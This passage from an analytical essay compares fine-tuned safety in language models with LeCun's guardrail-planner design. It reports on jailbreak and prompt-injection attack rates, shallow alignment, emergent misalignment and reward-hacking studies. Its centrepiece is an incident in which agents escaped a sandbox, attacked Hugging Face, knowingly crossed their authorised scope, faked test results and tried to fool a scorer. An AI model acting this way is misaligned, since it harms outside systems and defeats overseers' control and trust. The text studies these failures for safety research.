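An attacker uses sentences that the bad part is likely to produce and the good part is not. On average, each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the bad part by at least e^d. A small α lowers the starting odds, but they grow exponentially with prompt length, so the attacker needs only a few more sentences.

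From tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for d. The attack is hardest at 30 and 5, where the bad part has a weight of about one in ten trillion. With those values and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 ≈ 6.7, so seven sentences are enough.

If the training in the earlier example, with a reward gap of 5 and β = 1, acts by shrinking the weight of the bad part, it adds 5 to log(1/α). The attacker then needs one more sentence when d is 5, and an extra quarter of a sentence when d is 20.

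Common additions to training raise the price too, but none of those that Wolf and colleagues analyse makes the model safe from such prompts:

- If the company puts its own instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions.
- In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good part, and the attacker has to outweigh them with more text.
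- If the system draws n answers and shows the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(n)/d extra sentences. For 100 answers and d = 5, that is less than one.

Wolf and colleagues also tried the attack on a real model, Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract its bad part, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used sentences from the copy as the prompt. For the trait they call "agreeableness", the chat model's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. A company-style instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. On both behaviours they tested, their estimate of d was about five times lower for the pretrained model than for the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

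The theorem's assumptions only partly fit deployed systems. Assuming that the model is a mixture rules nothing out, because any probability distribution can be written as one. The strong assumption is that one part of the mixture stays bad after every prompt, even one full of refusals. The theorem also requires the model to treat a user's text as evidence about how its own text will continue. Chat models are trained on conversations that mark which words are the user's and which are the assistant's, so a well-trained model could in principle reply politely after ten abusive messages. Llama 2 did not stay polite in the experiment, but rudeness is easier to elicit than a correct synthesis route for a poison. No one has shown that the bad part of a current model meets the theorem's assumptions where dangerous knowledge is concerned.

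The theorem applies to the model's next sentence. Extending it to a page of instructions would mean treating larger blocks of text as the unit, with different values of α and d. The theorem also assumes that the model's weights are fixed. The proof does not cover a separate filter that reads the answer and can withhold it, or limits on how many attempts a user gets. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers should look at methods that control the model while it runs. Their result supports LeCun's view that training alone leaves a model vulnerable, but it does not extend to language models inside a larger system.

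### How deep into an answer the training reaches

A developer can make a harmful answer improbable by making any one of its tokens very unlikely, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Making the first token very unlikely is enough, even if every later token stays as likely as before.

Fine-tuning can greatly reduce how often a model gives harmful answers to direct requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the safety-trained versions that Meta and Google released. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the trained version to none. For Gemma, training cut the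 figure from 85.4% to 2.1%. Anyone who argues that fine-tuning does not work has to account for these reductions.

After safety training, Llama began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then forced the pretrained models, which had received no safety training, to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. The pretrained models had learned from ordinary writing that a text that starts with an apology usually continues with a refusal.

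Qi and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the trained and pretrained models, measured at each token of a harmful answer, was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They call this *shallow safety alignment*, and the two stages of safety training explain it fairly well. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for its own answers, and once nearly all of these start with a refusal, training almost never covers what the model would do after a harmful start.

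*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) add a mathematical reason, both arguing that the training signal is weaker at later positions in a response. According to the second paper, the text already written largely determines what comes next, so changing the weights mostly affects the tokens that start the refusal.

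Shallowness matters because a user can sometimes supply the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues inserted the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0% of cases.

Even perfect training on the RLHF objective might not stop a model from continuing a harmful answer after a forced opening. Suppose the reference model would refuse once in a thousand times after "Sure, here's a detailed guide". With a reward gap of 5 and β = 1, the optimal model would refuse about 13% of the time and continue with the guide the other 87%. The forced opening has the same effect as the prompt that raised the harmful answer to 99%.

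Training directly on such cases works much better. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on these examples and also on ordinary requests, so that it would stay useful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the same 330 instructions before and after this fine-tuning.

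| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a string found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings used to draw tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new examples trained the model to resist almost exactly the kind of attack that supplies the start of an answer, and those attacks nearly stopped working. The search-based attack resembles the examples less, and its success rate only halved. We would expect this pattern from LeCun's long-tail argument, although the training clearly had some effect beyond its own examples.

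Other developers have since made safety training reach further into a model's answers without building half-harmful examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the curriculum for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Across three models, total suppression of harmful tokens was about three times that of ordinary DPO. Between token positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Shallow alignment therefore seems to come from the usual training methods, which developers can partly correct, and is not inevitable in autoregressive models.

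The effect of fine-tuning also looks less shallow inside the network than in its output. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the network's internal activity at that point. The longer the answer went on, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. The network apparently contains information that its answer has become harmful, but in ordinary generation this information does not reliably make it stop.

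### Which parts of the network change

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) propose that a pretrained model already has the knowledge to answer a harmful request, and that safety training teaches it to choose between answering and refusing, with a few standard ways to refuse. An NC State press release, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, adds that current models make this choice at the beginning of the answer. It gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to steal money but is more likely to help if the user says the theft is meant to help people.

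Li and Kim removed small units from safety-trained networks and recorded whether safety or general usefulness suffered. Only 1.3 to 1.4% of the units mattered for safety alone, while others mattered for both safety and usefulness. When they froze the most important 7.5% of components and fine-tuned the rest for a new task, the model kept much more of its safety than it did under ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test, they trained LLaMA-7B to be safe by changing only the 20% of parameters that appeared to do nothing useful, with no loss of general performance. That test used only supervised fine-tuning, so results might differ with RLHF or DPO.

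An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers started with models that had received only supervised fine-tuning and looked for the neurons whose activity differed most after DPO. Copying the activity of about 20,000 of these neurons (2.9 to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model) into the version without DPO recovered more than 90% of the safety that DPO had added. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons did not have a comparable effect.

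Safety that depends on a small part of a model can be reliable, but it gives anyone who can edit the weights a small target. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a model with one billion parameters and found that its refusals depended on a narrow pattern of internal activity, which was linked to how repetitively the training examples began. More varied openings made the refusals harder to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage this small part by accident. Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising changes to the first five tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it.

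Most of these experiments need access to the weights, so outside researchers run them on open models, many of them small and now old. The makers of the largest models could usefully repeat the measurements on their own systems and publish the results. Until they do, it is uncertain how shallow the changes from fine-tuning are in the newest models.

### What a clean test proves

None of this internal evidence gives a failure rate, so a developer who wants one has to test. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

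p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. In Qi and colleagues' test, the trained Llama gave no harmful answers to 330 instructions, so the rule puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers at about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a limit of 0.57% for no failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight public test sets it reviews.

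The same paper also examines how often an unsafe model would pass. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt test with no failures. Bringing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts. At a failure rate of one in a hundred, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight test sets are at least that large. Public tests can therefore catch a model that fails often, but they are too small to show that a model fails rarely. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the rate assumed for the agent in the previous section, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

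When some trials fail, developers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives exact limits on the failure rate for any number of failures. All such limits require test prompts that resemble future use, independent trials, and a judge that recognises harm.

Actual tests often violate the independence assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results in AI developers' own documents. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. These counts can't be used directly in the formula. If a document gives "0%" without the number of trials, the reader can't compute any limit. The paper examines only one claim per developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices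 are.

Asking each question once can also hide failures, because the model samples its tokens at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models on the same prompts many times with the same settings. Every model tested failed some of the time. For the model used to calibrate the method, the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few samples but settled at a higher level after more.

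This matters most when someone is trying to make the model fail. If the answers are independent, a user who sends the plain request 1,000 times, at the 0.17% rate from the worked example, has an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With the prompt that leaves the rate at 40%, the chance is 78% after three attempts.

A larger test would not solve this problem, because it would still measure an average over prompts. Suppose one request in a billion uses a wording that always produces a harmful answer. That wording adds 0.0000001% to the average failure rate, and a test of three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

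Developers can hire people to attack the model, and a failed attack is useful evidence about how much skill and time an attack takes. But it doesn't bound what other attackers will achieve, since they may use methods the testers did not think of. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the related point that, in a long campaign of attacks, a record with no successful attacks bounds the risk only if the developer also has a model of what the attacker loses with each failed attempt.

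A developer can claim only that fine-tuning lowers the failure rate on inputs like the ones in the test. If the developer tests enough independent prompts from a fixed distribution, they can support that claim with a number and a confidence level, but no such number is available for inputs that an adversary chooses.

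## Where fine-tuned safety has failed

There have now been enough public failures of safety training to sort them by cause. Some begin with an input unlike anything in the training data. In others, further training either removed the model's refusals or taught it a narrow bad habit that spread to its other behavior. The most serious failure so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents kept trying to do a task after they ran out of permitted ways to do it.

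### Inputs unlike the training data

Developers train a model to refuse a sample of dangerous requests and expect it to refuse the rest, however people word them. Attackers keep finding wordings that the model doesn't refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker only has to find it once.

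The institute also measured how long the search took, which is more informative than a failure rate when an attacker picks the inputs. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Safeguards can include filters as well as training, so the improvement may not be due to training alone. Needing seven hours of expert work will deter a curious teenager, but not a group that has spent a year planning an attack.

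Some developers publish attack success rates by number of attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it included results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan used *prompt injections*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The table shows how often the attacker had succeeded after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

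| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

If each attempt on Claude had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because Claude resists nearly every attack in some situations and fails after a few attempts in others. So training does produce some robust behaviour, but attackers can look for the situations where a model is weak. By the hundredth attempt, even the best of the three models had failed more than half the time.

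Those models are now about a year old. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes regression tests that repeat the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, as well as new automated attacks. Passing a regression test shows that the developers have fixed a known weakness. The new attacks are a harder test, but their value depends on how well they imitate what inventive people will try later.

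Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that training against known attacks often leaves a model open to others, even ones that differ only slightly. They also point out that alignment depends on context. A question about toxins may be fine in a classroom but alarming elsewhere, and an attacker only has to pretend to be asking in a classroom. The researchers would rather treat a few capabilities, such as detailed help with making a pathogen deadlier, as off limits in every context.

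### Later training that undoes safety

Companies often fine-tune a model again for their own purposes, for instance on customer-service transcripts, and expect it to keep refusing dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. After they trained a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of test requests it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The Alpaca data wasn't designed to make either model misbehave. When the researchers deliberately tried to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, they needed only ten examples and less than 20 cents.

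These models are old, but the problem remains. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that standard safety training mostly suppresses capabilities rather than removing them, so further training can bring them back. *Unlearning* methods try to remove dangerous knowledge, but researchers have found that traces can survive and re-emerge. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. To do this well, they have to find nearly all of it, and a model may still work out some of the missing information from harmless text.

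LeCun's description of fine-tuning as a patch fits this kind of failure better than any other. The danger is greatest for open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can check customers' fine-tuning data and test the resulting model. However, LeCun's design has a similar weakness, since someone with full access to a planner could delete the guardrail term from its objective. That would take even less effort than retraining a language model.

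### Narrow training that spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4o's safety training can fail on subjects that later fine-tuning did not cover. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. Then they asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

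Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on insecure code that users had requested, supposedly for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore did not produce the misbehavior, which seems to come from training a model to harm users without telling them.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved well otherwise. A developer who tested this model without knowing the phrase could run thousands of prompts and find nothing wrong.

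The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and models with as few as half a billion parameters showed the effect.

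*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to something like a toxic character and that became more active after the narrow training. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned many kinds of characters from human writing, and the insecure code made a bad one more prominent. This resembles the mixture in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, except that training raises the weight of the bad part without a special prompt. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour, though somebody has to notice the problem first.

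In these experiments the researchers chose the bad data on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a failure that could more easily happen by accident. They gave a model documents describing how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including one where it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

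### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and told to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions allowed only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written in their reasoning.

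About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, and it relied on sandboxes to contain the models. As far as the investigators could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which is one made without training to refuse. Safety training should therefore have given the agents some tendency to stay within the task even with the classifiers off.

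Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from communicating. But on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that a shared service for installing software could also carry messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They got onto the internet through a flaw in the same service and found login details that people had left exposed. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

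The agents mostly tried to find out how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags without using the weakness. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They searched Hugging Face for information that would help them fool this scorer. OpenAI had not included such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted the computed flags and received full marks.

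Wijk and colleagues read records in which agents correctly described a limit and then crossed it, which nothing in the token loop prevents. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

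A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering. But of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours, more than 90% joined the attack. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. At least 20% showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked results, all of them small tests. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

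OpenAI's review of the models' training suggests how these habits formed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI says the models received rewards in cases like these, and that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

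On this account, fine-tuning helped to cause the break-in. The result somewhat resembles that of MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarded cheating spread to other behaviour, but the spread in July seems to have been narrower. The agents kept to their goal of passing the test and worked hard to help each other, sometimes ruining their own chances. They expressed little of the general malice that Betley and colleagues saw. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether fine-tuning was a cause, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace such conduct to specific training runs.

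Another reason for caution about the details is that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because they had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view. Their main findings also rest on quotations and counts that they tried to spot-check, but the percentages are probably rough.

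The behaviour started well before the three conditions OpenAI cites for the incident came together. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. All three clearly made things worse, but on 8 May an agent in training attacked the shared service without having received any messages from other agents. It had been given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it was trying to get online. It failed, but other agents had succeeded by the end of the month.

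### Conduct and containment

LeCun told Fortune on 1 October that the agents did what they had been asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky". There is good evidence that the sandboxes were leaky. On 27 June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. In early July, the staff found that agents had taken over the shared service. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the next message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

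LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) reports a related concern from within OpenAI, where one researcher thinks cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers are too far apart.

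The first part of LeCun's account is much weaker. OpenAI had given the agents a goal and a limit on how to reach it, and the agents broke the limit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". LeCun could reply that training had rewarded a passing score however the agents got it, regardless of the written instructions. That is a reasonable description of what went wrong, and it helps explain why the agents tried to get out, which a leaky sandbox does not. But it makes the break-in a failure of training as well as of containment.

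His reading does little to support his case against autoregressive models. If the problem was poor containment, the remedy is better containment, which would help with any architecture, including a planner whose designers had not forbidden attacks on other people's computers.

The explanation he plays down would support his case better. The agents stated that their actions were out of scope but took them anyway. A guardrail objective might have stopped a planner, but only if its designers had anticipated the violation and defined it in terms the planner could predict. OpenAI had also tried to impose a fixed limit from outside by denying the agents direct internet access. This limit failed because the software enforcing it had flaws OpenAI did not know about.

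Some of OpenAI's findings support the arguments LeCun made before the incident. The longer OpenAI allowed an agent to reason, the more likely it was to join the message board, as we would expect if each step carries some risk of harm. OpenAI also says the board put its models in a situation outside their usual training. Both findings are reasons to doubt that training alone will keep agents within bounds on long and unfamiliar tasks. But no planner has been put in the same situation, so we cannot tell whether LeCun's architecture would have done better.

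OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the ordinary version of its product would have behaved much better. When the company added the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. OpenAI also tested a simple form of predictive guardrail, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. This second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

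These are OpenAI's own results, some of them preliminary, and the company already knew what to look for when it obtained them. A hundredfold reduction might also be too small at this scale. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and a single agent that finds working credentials can pass them to hundreds of others. But most of the 700 joined an attack that a few agents had started, and the attack might not have started if a hundred times fewer agents had been willing to start one.

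### Repairs and filters

OpenAI responded to the break-in as if both explanations were partly right. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, which sets out the model's test results, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The evidence includes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

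*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, objects strongly to drawing general conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks. The numbers partly support this objection. By the rule of three, even a perfect record on 54,000 independent tasks would not rule out a failure rate of up to one in 18,000, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Everyday coding tasks also rarely recreate the conditions that caused the trouble, an impossible assignment and days to work on it. Still, comparing two models on the same tasks can show that one is better, even if it cannot show that either is safe enough.

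Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Staying within that scope was a behaviour OpenAI had been working on since July and had praised in GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. Evidently, a gain in one version may not carry over to the next. The case also supports testing, because OpenAI found the problem before the public had access to the model.

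An Anthropic study of August 2026 is more encouraging. Automated AI researchers worked on ten target failures and mitigated all ten, though a mitigated failure may still occur sometimes, and someone had already identified these failures. The study is relevant to LeCun's complaint that covering more of the long tail gets steadily more expensive. If AI systems can do much of the repair work, developers can fix many more rare failures than they could by hand, but they would still have to find those failures before an attacker does.

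Developers can also catch harmful answers that training has failed to prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained separate networks to check what users send to a model and what it writes back, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they added about 24% to the cost of running the model. In January 2026, Anthropic described a much cheaper version that refused 0.05% of production traffic.

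The classifiers prevented most of these failures without changing the model's weights, which is strong evidence against the idea that an autoregressive model cannot be controlled once its own training fails. But some attacks still succeeded when Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

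## How a planner with guardrail objectives works and what it guarantees

A classifier like Anthropic's checks text that a model has already written. LeCun would put the check earlier, inside the process that chooses what to do. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is his fullest account of how such a system would work. He calls it a position paper, credits other researchers with almost all of the ideas, and thinks making them work together will probably take many years.

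### The parts of the system

Suppose a household robot has to carry a kitchen knife from a counter to a table while someone is cooking nearby. In LeCun's design, a perception module turns the camera images into a list of numbers describing the state of the world, such as the positions of the knife, the table and the cook. A world model predicts how a given movement would change that state. It also fills in what the cameras cannot see, such as an arm behind an open cupboard door. It works with abstract descriptions instead of pixels because details like the exact folds of the cook's apron are unpredictable and don't matter to the task.

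A cost module gives each state a score, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. Part of the score is the intrinsic cost, which measures how bad the state is right now. Designers build it in, and later training may not change it. LeCun suggests that it should be high when, for example, a robot is near a fire or "wielding dangerous tools". The rest of the score comes from the critic, a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost.

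An actor module proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records. A configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, and the TC terms come from the critic. The designers fix each IC term, but the configurator sets the weights u and v and can change them from task to task.

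This leaves a gap in the safety claim. The knife robot would incur the cost for wielding a dangerous tool as soon as it picked up the knife, so the configurator might have to lower the weight on that cost to get the job done. If it set the weight to zero, even an immutable cost term would have no effect. LeCun warns that letting the configurator change the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make an agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control, so he would allow it only simple changes of weight. But setting a weight to zero is a simple change, and it switches the guardrail off. Designers could close the gap by fixing the weights of the safety terms as well. They have good reason to, since LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part of his design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into steps.

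The critic matters for harms that occur after the period the planner simulates. Suppose the robot leaves the knife at the edge of the table and a child picks it up ten minutes later. A planner that simulates the next 20 seconds will not predict the injury. The critic could still give the plan a high cost, but only if it has learned that a knife at the edge of a table tends to come before an injury. To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state from memory along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that cost. Protection against delayed harm therefore depends on a trained network, and its training data may not include rare accidents. The immutable part of the cost doesn't help here, because it scores only the states it receives.

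### From a cost to a movement

By the time of his 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun had separated the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the robot is from its goal, and guardrail objectives. The robot then chooses a movement in a repeating cycle:

1. The perception module estimates the current state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of H actions, a₁ to a_H.
3. The world model predicts the state that follows each action, s_t = Pred(s_{t−1}, a_t).
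4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it has a low-cost sequence.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, then observes the result and starts again.

In symbols, the actor looks for the actions a₁ to a_H that minimise

Σ [C_task(s_t) + λ × C_guard(s_t)], summed over t = 1 to H

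where H is the planning horizon, the number of steps the system looks ahead, and λ sets how heavily the guardrail counts.

The planner applies the guardrail objective to every predicted state in a plan. If it checked only the last state, a plan that ended with the knife on the table would satisfy the objective even if the blade had passed close to the cook's neck.

Replanning lets the robot respond when the cook does something unexpected, and more frequent replanning lets it respond sooner. A cook walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between plans if the robot replans ten times a second, but 1.4 metres if it replans once a second, so a robot that replans less often needs a wider margin.

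LeCun wants every module to be *differentiable*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that a differentiable module can estimate how a small change in its input would affect the objective, and can pass that information back to the modules before it. The actor can then calculate whether moving the arm slightly to the left would lower the total cost. This may fail when the cost jumps suddenly, as guardrail costs tend to do. For example, a cost that stays at zero until a blade touches someone gives the search no information about which direction is safer. Designers can make the cost rise gradually as the blade gets closer, or use methods that compare separate options, as chess programs do. But with ten possible movements at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, and the search can try only a tiny share of them.

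The cook's behaviour is uncertain, so the world model may predict several futures. With three possibilities at each step, 20 steps produce about 3.5 billion futures, so the system has to work with a sample. LeCun's 2022 design minimises the average cost, or a mixture of the average and the variance, and in the Harvard lecture he added planning for the worst case. The choice matters greatly for safety because a planner that minimises the average may accept a small chance of disaster. For example, if one path usually costs nothing but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing 5,000, its average cost is 5. That planner will choose it over a slower path that always costs 6, while one that plans for the worst case will take the slower path. But the planner can consider only the worst case in its sample. If it samples 100 futures, it has a 90% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of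 one in a thousand.

For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planners stacked in layers. An upper layer might plan to cross the kitchen and put the knife down, and a lower layer would work out the arm movements for each subgoal. In the Harvard slides, every layer has guardrails. Each layer needs its own description of the harm, because a plan to cross the kitchen doesn't specify where the blade will be. The upper guardrail would have to use a coarser measure of risk, such as how many people are in the room. In 2022 LeCun called planning in layers "a largely unsolved problem".

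### Turning plans into habits

LeCun describes full planning as "onerous". His design has a single world model, which can serve only one complex task at a time. He therefore gives the agent a faster way to act, called Mode-1 (planning is Mode-2). In Mode-1, a trained policy network maps the perceived state directly to an action.

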